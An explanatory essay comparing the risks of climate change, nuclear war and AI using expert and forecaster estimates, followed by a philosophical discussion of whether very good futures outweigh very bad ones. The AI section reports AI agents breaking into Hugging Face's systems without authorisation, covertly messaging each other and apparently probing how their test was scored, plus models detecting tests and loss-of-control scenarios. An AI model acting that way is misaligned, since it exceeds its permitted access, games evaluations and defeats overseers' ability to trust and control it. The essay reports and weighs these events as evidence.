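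Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) accepted in *Reply to Burgess et al* that emissions that high look unlikely, but pointed out that the world could still reach those temperatures in other ways. Even if we knew how much carbon dioxide people would emit, the warming would remain uncertain. The IPCC's best estimate is 3°C for each doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, with a likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C, and values far above the best estimate are more probable than values far below it. Emissions could also continue for longer than the models assume. The team also distrusted the economic projections, and compared climate policy to buying insurance against a disaster.

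UNEP's latest figure of 2.8°C supports the critics on emissions, since it is in the middle of the range they preferred. The heat projection now looks early rather than absurd, because its scenario reaches 2.8°C of warming by about 2070, while UNEP expects current policies to lead to that level around 2100. Societies would have thirty more years to prepare, which matters a lot, but many of the same places would still become dangerously hot.

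The reply also contains a calculation that deserves more scepticism. Kemp and colleagues divide climate risk into five layers: emissions, the response of the Earth system, the impacts, the fragility of societies and how people react. They suppose that each layer has a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe, and that the layers are independent:

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.05

This gives a 5% chance of catastrophe. But the 99% is an assumption, and the formula treats a failure in any one layer as enough to cause a catastrophe. High emissions would kill a quarter of humanity only if they produced strong warming, the warming caused severe harm, and societies handled that harm badly. If a catastrophe required all five layers to fail, the same assumptions would give 0.01⁵, or one chance in ten billion.

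Neither calculation is realistic, because not every layer has to fail and a failure in one makes failure in the next more likely. Even moderate emissions could lead to catastrophe if the Earth system responded very badly. This leaves the probability of a climate-driven global catastrophe somewhere between negligible and a few per cent, and nobody has a good method for narrowing that range. Extinction is much less likely still, and even Hayhoe, a critic of the Gates memo, doesn't expect it.

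### Nuclear war

Nine countries had an estimated 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, the standard source for these counts. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use, and the United States and Russia owned around 83% of those. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads were on ballistic missiles kept ready to launch at short notice.

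This is far below the peak of about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s. But Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces* that the usable stockpile grew by roughly 130 warheads in a year. SIPRI expects the total inventory to start rising too, because the United States and Russia are dismantling old warheads more slowly while new deployments speed up. China has about 620 warheads and is adding to them faster than any other country. Even if it had more than 1,000 by 2030, it would have only about a quarter as many as the United States or Russia has now.

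The New START treaty expired in February 2026, and nothing replaced it. It had limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each and had let each country check on the other. Without it, military planners on each side know less about the other's forces and have more reason to assume the worst, even if neither country wants a war.

A nuclear war would probably begin with a smaller conflict or a mistake. SIPRI considers missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads especially destabilising, because a country under attack may not be able to tell which kind is coming. It is similarly concerned about missiles that carry several warheads aimed at different targets. Destroying one of these before launch removes several warheads at once, so each side has a reason to shoot first in a crisis.

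During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear-related roles. Both governments then took steps to avoid escalation. This is some evidence that deterrence works, but also some evidence that the two countries came within a few bad decisions of nuclear war.

#### How many people would die?

In a large nuclear war, the blasts, fires and radiation would kill tens or hundreds of millions of people, and famine might kill far more. Burning cities would send soot into the upper atmosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out. The soot would block sunlight for years, causing a nuclear winter in which temperatures would fall and harvests would fail across the world, including in countries that weren't bombed.

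*Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock production due to climate disruption from nuclear war soot injection* (Lili Xia and colleagues, 2022) uses a climate model, then crop and fishery models, to estimate the effects of six nuclear wars of different sizes. The table shows three of them. The last column gives the number of people who would have no food by the end of the second year if countries stopped trading food.

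| War | Soot (million tonnes) | Direct deaths | People without food |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 small weapons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, 250 larger weapons | 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| United States and Russia, 4,400 weapons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The smallest war would kill 3% or 4% of humanity. That is more people than the Second World War killed, but too few to count as a global catastrophe under either definition. The two larger wars would count. Even the largest would leave survivors, most probably in places such as Australia and New Zealand, where food production holds up better in the models.

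Scientists mainly disagree about how much soot a nuclear war would send high into the atmosphere. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory modelled a war between India and Pakistan using 100 weapons. They found that most of the smoke would stay low enough for rain to remove it, so the effect on the climate would be small. Researchers who expect a nuclear winter objected that the team had simulated a fire in an area with too little to burn. Nobody can test this by experiment, and the records of the Second World War's firestorms are poor.

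In *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review for Congress, the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine traced the effects of nuclear war from the choice of targets through fire, smoke and climate to food and society. They found large uncertainties and missing data, and called for better models rather than settling on a death toll. This is a good reason to distrust the exact figures in the table. But even if soot had a fraction of the effect that Xia and colleagues found, famine after the largest war could still kill hundreds of millions of people on top of those killed directly. Trade and emergency foods could save many of them, or governments could hoard food and make the famine worse.

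#### A small chance every year

People often describe the yearly risk of nuclear war as low, and it probably is. But small yearly risks add up. Martin Hellman, an engineer at Stanford, put the chance that deterrence fails at roughly 1% a year. If that stayed constant and each year were independent of the last, the chance of at least one failure in 75 years, roughly a lifetime, would be:

1 − 0.99⁷⁵ ≈ 0.53

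So a disaster whose risk a person could reasonably ignore in any given year is more likely than not to happen in her lifetime. At 0.1% a year, the same calculation gives about 7%. The constant rate is a simplification, since the risk was surely higher during the Cuban missile crisis than in 1995, but the result depends mainly on the average rate.

Other estimates are lower than Hellman's. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 experienced forecasters for *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024). The median expert gave a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045, and the median forecaster gave 1%. If those rates continued for 75 years, the chances over the whole period would be roughly 17% and 4%.

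History limits these estimates a little. There has been no nuclear war in the roughly 77 years since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. If the risk had averaged 5% a year, the chance of that would have been only about 2%, so an average that high is hard to believe. The chance would have been 46% at 1% a year and 93% at 0.1% a year, so history barely helps us choose between the lower estimates.

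### Artificial intelligence

AI could contribute to a catastrophe in two main ways. People might misuse it, for example to design a pathogen or attack a power grid. Or people might lose control of AI systems, with no clear way to regain it. Misuse requires a person who wants to do harm and a system able to help. Loss of control requires a system that is very capable, that pursues something its developers didn't intend, and that people can't stop in time.

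More than 100 experts wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired and over 30 countries supported. The report notes that several companies had released models with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make biological weapons. The tests did not establish that the models would help. Making a pathogen takes laboratory skill as well as instructions, and there is little direct evidence of how much AI helps.

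They reported that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. They judged that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at a level that would allow loss of control. They also found that some models were increasingly able to detect tests, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring.

That judgement dates from February 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without authorisation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, exchanging messages that they were not supposed to be able to send. The attack seemed aimed mainly at working out how the test was scored. In the same month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three outside organisations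 during misconfigured tests.

These incidents are good evidence that capable AI systems sometimes take harmful actions that nobody asked for, and can do so in large numbers. They are also evidence about warning time, because OpenAI took about a week after the attack to find that its agents were probably responsible. They are only weak evidence about extinction, because the agents were working on a task that people had given them, people contained them, and breaking into a company takes far less than overpowering humanity. Someone who thought the chance of extinction was one in a thousand in June should probably have thought it somewhat higher in August, but not ten times higher.

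The main dispute about AI is over the steps that would lead to catastrophe. Sceptics such as the RAND researchers stress that killing everyone would be hard, because people live on remote islands and in submarines, and machines depend on supply chains that people run. People who are more worried reply that these are obstacles for today's systems, and that a much more capable AI could wait until machines ran the supply chains. They add that a permanent loss of human control would be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived.

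#### What AI researchers think

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Katja Grace and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The average was much higher because a minority gave very high estimates.

The wording of the question affected the answers. The median was 10% among respondents whose version named a cause, humans' inability to control advanced AI, and 5% among those whose version didn't. But losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more probable than all the ways combined. Different people answered the two versions, so no one contradicted themselves, but with samples this large the most likely explanation is that naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine,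 which is the bias Pinker complained about. This doesn't mean the true probability is small, only that the difference between 5% and 10% is too unreliable to base conclusions on.

The survey also dates from late 2023, which is old for this field. A newer survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, from April and May 2026, asked a panel of experts when AI would outdo very good professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert expected it around 2050, and the median superforecaster, a person with an outstanding record in forecasting contests, expected it in 2047. These forecasts don't measure danger, but if both groups are right, most of this century's risk from very capable AI would fall in roughly its last fifty years.

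### Estimates that cover several risks

Toby Ord published the best-known table of existential risks in his book *The Precipice* (2020). He estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 6, and added that any of his figures could easily be wrong by a factor of three. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts up to 2100 and spent months trying to persuade one another. The tournament's definition of a catastrophe was an event that kills at least 10% of humanity within five years. The headline results don't include a separate figure for climate change.

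| | Ord: existential catastrophe within 100 years | Tournament: catastrophe by 2100 (superforecasters / experts) | Tournament: extinction by 2100 (superforecasters / experts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | – | – |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 4% / 8% | 0.07% / 0.55% |
| AI | 1 in 10 | 2% / 12% | 0.4% / 3% |
| All causes | 1 in 6 | 9% / 20% | 1% / 6% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear war was about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to kill everyone. People who accept both estimates could therefore worry more about nuclear weapons if they care mostly about people alive today, or more about AI if they care mostly about whether humanity has a future.

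Both sets of figures are now dated. Ord reviewed his in a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen, because the highest emissions had become less likely and scientists had narrowed the range of possible warming. He thought the nuclear risk had risen because of the war in Ukraine and the decline of arms control. For AI, he saw both good and bad developments.

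#### Why experts and superforecasters disagree

After months of argument in the tournament, the AI specialists and the superforecasters had barely moved towards each other. One explanation is that people who think AI may kill everyone are more likely to make a career of studying it, so a panel of specialists would lean towards alarm even if the evidence didn't support it. Superforecasters tend to start from how often similar things have happened. Humanity has never gone extinct, so they start with a probability near zero and need a lot of persuading to raise it. This works well for elections and wars, but less well for a technology with no close precedent.

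The Forecasting Research Institute then examined the disagreement about AI more closely in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), which brought together 22 people in two groups, one concerned and one sceptical. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. They read each other's arguments and looked for near-term events that would change their minds, but ended up disagreeing about as much as before. The sceptics mostly thought that change would be slower and that people would have time to respond. The groups' forecasts of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years were much closer together.

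By 2025 enough of the tournament's short-term questions had been settled for the institute to score them. The superforecasters were no more accurate overall than the experts. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters' median date for an AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035 and the experts' was 2030, but an AI reached it in July 2025. Participants who gave high estimates of extinction risk were about as accurate on the short-term questions as those who gave low ones.

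This weakens the usual reason for trusting the lower estimates, that superforecasters have the better record. It doesn't show that the higher estimates are right, because someone who correctly predicts that AI will win a medal in mathematics could still be wrong to predict that it will kill people.

### Are the numbers mere guesses?

Pinker thinks such figures only measure an expert's confidence. He is right that none of them is a measured frequency, and anyone who quotes Ord's 1 in 10 as though it were a laboratory result is misusing it. But some judgements are better than others, even when they aren't measurements. A doctor who gives a patient a 70% chance of surviving an unusual operation hasn't watched a thousand identical patients have it. People still have good reason to prefer her judgement to a stranger's, especially if, when she gives patients that figure, about 70% of them survive.

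There are also ways to catch a bad estimate. A 5% annual risk of nuclear war is hard to defend because there has been no nuclear war since 1949. Estimates are inconsistent if they rate one route to extinction as more likely than extinction by any route. Scoring people's answers to short-term questions shows who is overconfident. None of these checks can confirm that the chance of extinction from AI is 3% and not 0.3%, because forecasts of extinction can't be scored over many cases. Kemp and colleagues note that even superforecasters can't accurately predict political events more than about a year ahead, and the tournament asked about the next 78 years.

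Governments can't always avoid judging how likely catastrophes are. Kemp and colleagues say that climate damage involves "deep uncertainty", in which nobody can assign objective probabilities, and suggest that governments could instead compare policies by their worst outcomes. That works when only one option has a terrible worst case. But Kemp and colleagues also discuss solar geoengineering, which means spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. It might prevent extreme warming, but if a war interrupted the spraying, temperatures would rise sharply, and this could be worse than the warming it had prevented. Using geoengineering and not using it both have a terrible worst case, so a government choosing between them would have to ask which was more likely.

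The tournament's experts and superforecasters differed by a factor of about eight on the probability of extinction from AI, but either estimate easily justifies some work on preventing it. The figures can't settle whether AI should get twice as much money as nuclear weapons, because modest changes in them would reverse the answer. Ignoring any of the three risks would require confidence that the low estimates are right, and the figures don't justify that confidence.

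### The three risks compared

The probabilities in the table below are the rough ranges discussed above, and the climate column has no trustworthy figure for catastrophe. The last row shows whether the source of the danger also offers great benefits. Fossil fuels made much of the world rich, but clean energy can now meet most of the same needs. Supporters of nuclear weapons claim that the weapons prevent large wars, which would mean avoiding a harm rather than gaining something new. AI is different because many of the people who fear it also expect it to cure diseases and end poverty, so giving it up could mean losing a great deal.

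| | Climate change | Nuclear war | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies; global catastrophe from negligible to a few per cent; Ord's existential estimate 1 in 1,000 | Global catastrophe by 2100: 4% to 8%; extinction 0.07% to 0.55% | Global catastrophe by 2100: 2% to 12%; extinction 0.4% to 3% |
| Worst credible outcome | Failed harvests, wars and tipping points together kill a tenth of humanity or more | Famine kills about five billion people | Extinction, or permanent loss of human control |
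| Speed | Decades to centuries | Hours for the attacks, years for the famine | Unknown; perhaps days, perhaps decades |
| Warning time | Decades for warming, possibly little for some tipping points | Weeks or days in a crisis, under an hour after launch | Unknown; incidents give some warning, but systems may behave differently in tests |
| Reversibility | Temperature partly reversible; lost species and ice sheets are not on any human timescale | Soot clears in about a decade; survivors could probably rebuild | Misuse may be recoverable; loss of control might not be |
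| Does the source also promise a very good future? | Little that clean energy can't provide | No | Yes |

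## Is a very good future as good as a very bad future is bad?

The argument for caring equally about very good and very bad futures has two premises. The first is that people should weigh possible futures by expected value. The second is that a very good future can be as far above extinction as a very bad one is below it. If both are true, a 5% chance of the good future matters as much as a 5% chance of the bad one.

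Most opponents dispute the second premise. The extreme version of their view, that no amount of happiness can make up for any suffering, is very hard to believe. Milder versions are difficult to refute, and giving even modest extra weight to suffering can change whether humanity's survival seems good.

### What "as large" means

Philosophers often use gambles to compare the sizes of goods and bads. For example, we can compare certain extinction, which counts as zero, with a coin toss that leads to a very good future on heads and a very bad one on tails. If the toss is as good as extinction, the good future is as good as the bad one is bad. If the toss is worse, the bad future is more bad than the good one is good. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay on how hard it would be to reach a near-best future, measures good futures in the same way. A near-best future is more than twice as good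 as another future if a 50–50 gamble between the near-best future and extinction is better than the other future for certain.

These comparisons rank prospects by how good they are, but they don't settle what anyone is permitted to do. Someone could think a gamble is better than a safe but mediocre future and still think it wrong to take that gamble on everyone else's behalf.

Two futures of equal size deserve equal weight by definition, so the remaining disagreement is about whether the best futures humanity could reach are as large as the worst. Someone who would refuse the coin toss for any future that people could realistically build thinks the worst futures are bigger, and she can think so without misunderstanding expected value.

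### Four possible futures

The numbers in this example are invented.

| Future | Value | Probability | Value × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very good | +100 | 10% | +10 |
| Fair | +10 | 60% | +6 |
| Extinct | 0 | 20% | 0 |
| Very bad | −100 | 10% | −10 |

The expected value is 6. Now suppose that people can move one percentage point of probability from one future to another:

Extinct to fair: 0.01 × 10 = 0.1

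Fair to very good: 0.01 × 90 = 0.9

Very bad to extinct: 0.01 × 100 = 1.0

Moving a point from very bad to extinct adds 1.0, and moving a point from extinct to very good also adds 1.0, so a very good future is as good as a very bad one is bad. Moving a point from fair to very good adds slightly less, 0.9, but only because a fair future already has some value. If the same sum of money could move either two points from fair to very good or one point from very bad to extinct, improving the fair future would do more good, adding 1.8 rather than 1.0.

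If bads count triple, the very bad future is worth −300. Removing one point of it now adds 3.0, and the hopeful project loses. The overall expected value changes too:

10 + 6 + 0 − 30 = −14

In this example, humanity's prospects become worse than extinction once bad things count for more than 1.6 times as much as good things.

A person can arrive at a downside-focused view without thinking that suffering is all that matters, if she gives very bad futures moderate extra weight and her forecast is gloomy. Suppose a vaccine against some future plague moves one point from extinction to survival without changing how the survivors fare, and that the point is split among the other three futures in their existing proportions. The vaccine adds 0.075 with equal weights but subtracts 0.175 if very bad futures get triple weight. A person who accepted the triple weight would work on making very bad futures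 less likely and would have mixed feelings about work that only keeps humanity alive.

### Negative utilitarianism

Negative utilitarians often go much further than counting bads triple. The idea comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who wrote that "pain cannot be outweighed by pleasure" and that people should demand the least avoidable suffering for all. In 1958 R. N. Smart replied by imagining a weapon that could kill everyone instantly and painlessly. Everyone who goes on living will suffer at least a little, so someone who cared only about minimising suffering ought to use it. Popper answered that he had meant his principle only as a rule of thumb for public policy.

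Smart's argument has a gap, as Mogensen (2023) points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, because killing every human would leave the animals, whose suffering might go up or down. The view therefore implies that human extinction would be better only if it reduced suffering overall. But it still implies that the end of all sentient life would be better, which most people will find little easier to accept.

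In *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, Ord argues against several versions of negative utilitarianism. If happiness counts for nothing, a joyful utopia is no better than a dull world where people have only muzak and potatoes to enjoy. If happiness matters only for choosing between outcomes with equal suffering, it would be right to reduce the utopia to that dull world to stop one person from pricking her thumb on a rose, even if she thought the smell of the rose was worth it.

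These examples are convincing, but someone can hold neither version and still think that suffering counts for more than happiness, perhaps three times as much. Ord doubts that this means anything. If we measure happiness and suffering by their moral importance, a unit of one is as important as a unit of the other by definition. The only alternative he can think of is to measure them by how much they add to or subtract from a person's own wellbeing. But suppose everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering to get 10 units of happiness, as people do when they sprint for a bus to reach the theatre on time. Each person gains 5 units overall. If suffering counts three times as much, the moral value of each trade is 10 − 15 = −5, so the trades would be wrong even though they benefit everyone.

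Ord's argument works best for trades within one life. In a choice between futures, the people who suffer and the people who are happy are usually different people. Someone could let each person weigh her own suffering and happiness equally, and give extra weight only to lives that are bad on the whole. This view would still allow a person to sprint for the bus, but a very bad future would be worse than a very good future is good.

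Supporters of the view also think critics have held it to an unfair standard. Knutsson (2016) complains that Ord makes strong claims without caveats or references to work that disputes them. Center for Reducing Suffering's *On purported positive goods outweighing suffering* observes that classical utilitarians, who count happiness and suffering equally, rarely defend in detail the assumption that one can outweigh the other. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering, even Johan Gustafsson, who wrote a paper against negative utilitarianism, acknowledges that many of the common objections to it have counterparts against classical utilitarianism. For example, a classical utilitarian would have to approve of killing everyone painlessly if a sufficiently happier population would take their place. Smart's weapon is therefore a problem for both theories, although a negative utilitarian would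 have to approve of using it even if no one replaced the people killed.

Ord doesn't object to people focusing on suffering for practical reasons. He thinks a classical utilitarian can reasonably do so when relieving misery is easier than creating happiness.

### Do pleasure and pain cost the same energy?

Benthamite, who makes short philosophy videos, suggests a different answer to Ord's question about units. One unit of happiness would be the most happiness that a brain made of a fixed number of particles could feel, and one unit of suffering would be the most suffering that a brain made of the same number could feel. A negative utilitarian could then say how many units of happiness it takes to outweigh one unit of suffering.

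Carl Shulman, in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012), had already asked how those two brains would compare. He imagined some computers designed to produce the most pleasure per joule and others designed to produce the most pain. By default he expected the two amounts to be equal, because pleasure and pain make similar demands on consciousness, memory and decision-making. If a civilisation spread across the galaxy and built these computers on a large scale, they would matter far more to a hedonistic utilitarian than all the life on Earth. The future would then be good overall as long as the civilisation built moderately more computers for pleasure than for pain.

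A commenter called Gwern objected that far more arrangements of matter are deadly than healthy, so pain may be easier to produce than pleasure. Shulman replied that evolution linked pain to bodily damage because the link was useful, and an artificial mind wouldn't need that link.

Knutsson (2017) raises a more basic problem. He compares asking whether a joule can produce more pleasure or more pain to asking whether it can produce more fear or more pride. Nobody can answer the second question without knowing what counts as one unit of each, and he thinks pleasure and pain are no clearer. He adds that even if machines for producing pleasure and pain were equally efficient, the one for pain might be easier to build.

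Even if happiness and suffering took equal energy to produce, that wouldn't prove they matter equally. Someone who accepted all of Shulman's engineering claims could still refuse a coin toss between the two machines. Shulman accepts this, and separates the physical question from how much a person cares about each result. His argument does weaken one reason for pessimism, the idea that more suffering than happiness is physically possible.

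### Happy lives and miserable lives

Many people who reject negative utilitarianism accept a different asymmetry, which philosophers often trace to Jan Narveson. A couple have a strong reason not to have a child they know would live in constant agony, but they don't seem to have any duty to have a child they know would be happy. The general claim is that adding miserable lives makes the world worse, while adding happy ones makes it neither better nor worse.

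Almost everyone who would live in a very good long-term future doesn't exist yet. If the asymmetry is right, their happiness wouldn't make that future better than extinction, but the misery of people in a very bad future would make it worse than extinction. The coin toss between the two futures would then be much worse than extinction.

Some philosophers have inferred that the asymmetry favours extinction, since any long future will include some miserable lives and the happy ones count for nothing. Mogensen argues that this doesn't follow. He uses cases like these, where the numbers stand for how well each person's life goes:

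| Outcome | Afryea | Beom-seok |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 5 | Never exists |
| Unequal | 5 | 1 |
| Equal | 4 | 4 |

"Equal" is better than "Unequal" because the same two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, have more welfare in total and no inequality. "Unequal" isn't worse than "Alone" because it only adds Beom-seok, whose life is worth living. So "Equal" can't be worse than "Alone", since "Unequal" would then be even worse. But "Equal" differs from "Alone" only in that Afryea is worse off and Beom-seok exists. Adding Beom-seok, which was supposed to be neutral, has therefore cancelled Afryea's loss. A similar argument shows that happy lives can cancel miserable ones, so a future with both need not be worse than no future.

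David Benatar, who thinks coming into existence is always a harm, makes a similar mistake about single lives. He accepts that a life of mild pleasure and no pain would be no worse than never existing. A life with much more pleasure and a little pain is surely better than that one, so it can't be worse than never existing.

Unfortunately, neutral additions cancel good things as well. If Beom-seok came into existence at 1 and Afryea rose from 5 to 6, the same kind of reasoning would imply that the result was no better than Afryea alone at 5. So someone who accepts the asymmetry can avoid wishing for extinction but will struggle to say that survival is better, even if nearly everyone in the future would be happy.

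As a compromise, critical-level utilitarians hold that a new life improves the world only if its welfare is above some positive level. If that level is 3, a life at +10 adds 7 and a life at −10 subtracts 13, almost twice as much. But the proportional difference shrinks as lives become more extreme. At +100 and −100, the figures are 97 and 103. Someone could therefore be cautious about creating ordinary lives and still think that a future of wonderful lives would be nearly as good as a future of terrible lives would be bad. The drawback is that adding a life at +2 makes the world worse, even though the person living it would be glad to be alive.

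### Suffering that no happiness could outweigh

In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022) shows how two ordinary-sounding beliefs lead to something close to negative utilitarianism. The first is that some number of lives of extreme torture, say ten billion, would be worse than any number of lives that are almost but not quite worth living. The second is that any number of good lives can be outweighed by enough lives not worth living, even if they are only slightly bad.

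He first shows that one tortured life must also be worse than any number of slightly bad ones. If it were no worse than a thousand of them, then two tortured lives would be no worse than two thousand slightly bad ones, and ten billion would be no worse than ten trillion, which contradicts the first belief. By the second belief, for any population of wonderful lives, some number of slightly bad lives outweighs them all. A single tortured life is worse than that many slightly bad lives, so it also outweighs the wonderful ones, however many there are.

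The proof also assumes that we can rank any two populations, that the rankings are consistent, and that people unaffected by a choice don't change which option is better. Giving up the first assumption helps very little, because Mogensen shows that some fixed number of tortured lives would still outweigh any amount of happiness. Even if that number were ten billion, it would be tiny compared with 10²⁸, one estimate of the expected number of future people.

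Mogensen is more interested in what people have to give up to avoid the conclusion than in getting them to accept it. One option is to reject the first belief and accept that enough slightly bad lives would be worse than ten billion tortured ones. Ord's essay contains a reason to do so. Consider a long series of pains from agony down to a pinprick, with barely noticeable steps between them. If no single step makes the pain infinitely less bad, agony is only finitely many times worse than a pinprick. To use invented numbers, if there were 100 steps and each halved the badness, agony would be 2¹⁰⁰ (roughly a million trillion trillion) times as bad as a pinprick. Some amount of happiness would still outweigh the agony.

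This argument defeats the claim that nothing could ever outweigh extreme suffering, unless there is an unnoticed sudden jump at one of the steps. It gives much weaker support to caring equally about very good and very bad futures, because the happiness required to outweigh extreme suffering might be more than any real future could contain. In that case, a person who accepts the argument would reach the same practical conclusions as a negative utilitarian.

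The other option is to reject the second belief and say that some lives are so good that no number of slightly bad lives could outweigh them. Mogensen suggests that autonomy or meaning might have this kind of importance, so that no amount of milder pleasure or pain could outweigh them. This could matter a great deal for judging the present world, which contains about 20 billion chickens and an immense number of ants. If most of those animals have slightly bad lives, they could together easily outweigh human happiness, unless the best human lives are good in this special way.

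Many readers find the original conclusion appealing when they read Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas, a joyful city whose happiness depends on the misery of one imprisoned child. Some citizens leave when they learn the truth. Mogensen thinks readers sympathise with those who leave because the citizens are wronging the child, and he doesn't have the same reaction when he imagines a child suffering far away for unrelated reasons. This seems right, since walking away doesn't help the child.

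Even if no amount of happiness could outweigh a tortured life, extinction could still be a disaster. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on the weight of suffering* argues that death, murder and the violation of rights may be about as bad as torture, so killing everyone to prevent torture might make things worse. This is a reasonable argument against violent extinction, but a weaker one against humanity dying out because people stopped having children.

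### Is there a limit to how good a future can be?

Forethought considers a choice between a guaranteed society of a hundred billion happy, free people who have ended war and almost all suffering, and a gamble with a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and extinction otherwise. If value grows in proportion to the resources that people use well, the gamble is far better, because a civilisation could eventually spread over billions of galaxies. Most people would think it mad to prefer the gamble. They can avoid this result by supposing that extra happiness adds less and less value, much as economists assume extra income does, and that the value of a future has an upper limit.

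It is harder to believe in a limit on how bad a future can be than in a limit on how good it can be. However terrible a dystopia was, it seems that making it bigger could make it twice as bad. In one of Forethought's illustrations, the best feasible future is worth 1, the happy society 0.8 and the worst feasible future −10,000. On those figures, a chance of about 1 in 10,000 of the worst future would cancel out an otherwise certain best one. This is a more sophisticated reason to focus on the downside than negative utilitarianism, because happiness has real value, but only up to a limit.

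But the limit may have little effect on how humanity's possible futures compare. The most natural version applies to the universe as a whole, which probably contains vast numbers of other civilisations. Humanity could then change the total only slightly, and over such a small change the curve is almost straight. Each addition to happiness on Earth would count for nearly as much as the last, and goods and bads of equal size could balance again.

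The limit could apply only to humanity's own contribution, but then both ways of combining goods and bads have unattractive results. One way is to add up goods and bads separately and apply the same limit to each total. If one happy solar system gets more than halfway to the best possible score, one miserable solar system gets more than halfway to the worst. A civilisation with 10²² flourishing solar systems would then lose more than half its value if it also contained a single miserable one. The other way is to subtract bads from goods before applying the limit. A future with a million galaxies of misery, balanced exactly by happiness, would then be as good as extinction, and adding one more happy solar system would make that future excellent.

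People who aren't sure which theory is right can't simply take an average, because the theories don't share a scale. Forethought compares two plans. The cautious one has a 90% chance of the happy society and no chance of dystopia, while the ambitious one has a 70% chance of a near-best future and a 10% chance of dystopia. One way of combining the theories makes the ambitious plan far worse than extinction, and another makes it much better than the cautious one.

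### Loss aversion and negativity bias

People tend to react more strongly to bad events than to good ones, which psychologists call negativity bias. Roy Baumeister and colleagues reviewed the evidence in "Bad Is Stronger Than Good" (2001). A related finding about choices is loss aversion, where many people would turn down a coin toss that could win them $150 or lose them $100, even though they would gain $25 on average.

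These findings describe how people react, so they don't by themselves show what is worth preventing. Loss aversion is particularly poor evidence about value because it depends on where people start. Reducing Ord's utopia to a world of muzak and potatoes sounds monstrous, while failing to turn that world into the utopia sounds like a pity, even though both cases compare the same two worlds. Anyone who weighs outcomes by expected value has to treat the difference as equally large in both cases, so loss aversion probably leads people to undervalue very good futures that nobody has yet enjoyed.

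The intensity of experiences is better evidence. *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?* observes that most people can't name any emotional event for which they would endure torture of the same length. If the worst pains are more intense than the best pleasures, it isn't a bias to care more about them.

On the other hand, Bertrand Russell wrote that love brought him such ecstasy that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of it. Forethought reasonably suspects he was exaggerating.

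Shulman thinks evolution explains the difference. A deadly injury prevents an animal from having any more offspring, whereas a single act of sex produces a few at most, so pain had to be the stronger signal. If he is right, the asymmetry is real in humans and other animals but needn't hold for minds that people design or alter. Ordinary experience would then be a reasonable guide to the next few decades but a poor guide to the far future.

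The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* questions whether the best pleasure could match the worst pain. Perhaps people mostly seek relief from needs and desires, and have nothing further to gain once they are perfectly content. Some Epicureans similarly held that pleasure reaches its limit when pain is gone. But a person who is already comfortable may still want to hear a favourite piece of music, and she doesn't seem wrong to think she would gain something from it.

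### Are very good futures more likely?

Someone can give very good and very bad futures equal weight and still think one is more likely than the other. Far more people want to create happiness for its own sake than misery, so one might expect very good futures to be more likely. Shulman similarly argues that even quite weak benevolence could make the future good.

But people cause a lot of suffering without wanting to. Forethought estimates that tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery each year because people want cheap food. Future societies might treat digital minds just as carelessly, if such minds can suffer. A commenter on Shulman's post suggested that some people might also threaten to create suffering to extort resources from those who care about it. Good intentions offer less protection against moderately bad futures than against the very worst ones.

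*Axiological Cluelessness* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, argues that we may know nothing about whether the far future will be good or bad. Economic and political forecasts become unreliable within about ten years, while some arguments for preventing extinction assume that people will have good lives for millions or billions of years. If we do know nothing, the paper argues, we should treat good and bad futures as equally likely, which gives the long-term future an expected value of zero. The main reason to prevent extinction would then be that it would kill people.

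The claim that we know nothing about how good the future will be is a strong one. Forecasters can't predict the economy of the 2050s, but it doesn't follow that a society trying to reduce suffering is as likely to increase it as to reduce it. Even if the expected value of the future were zero, it would still be worth making a better future more likely. In the four-future example, moving one percentage point of probability from the very bad future to the very good one adds 2.0 to the expected value, whatever the starting probabilities are.

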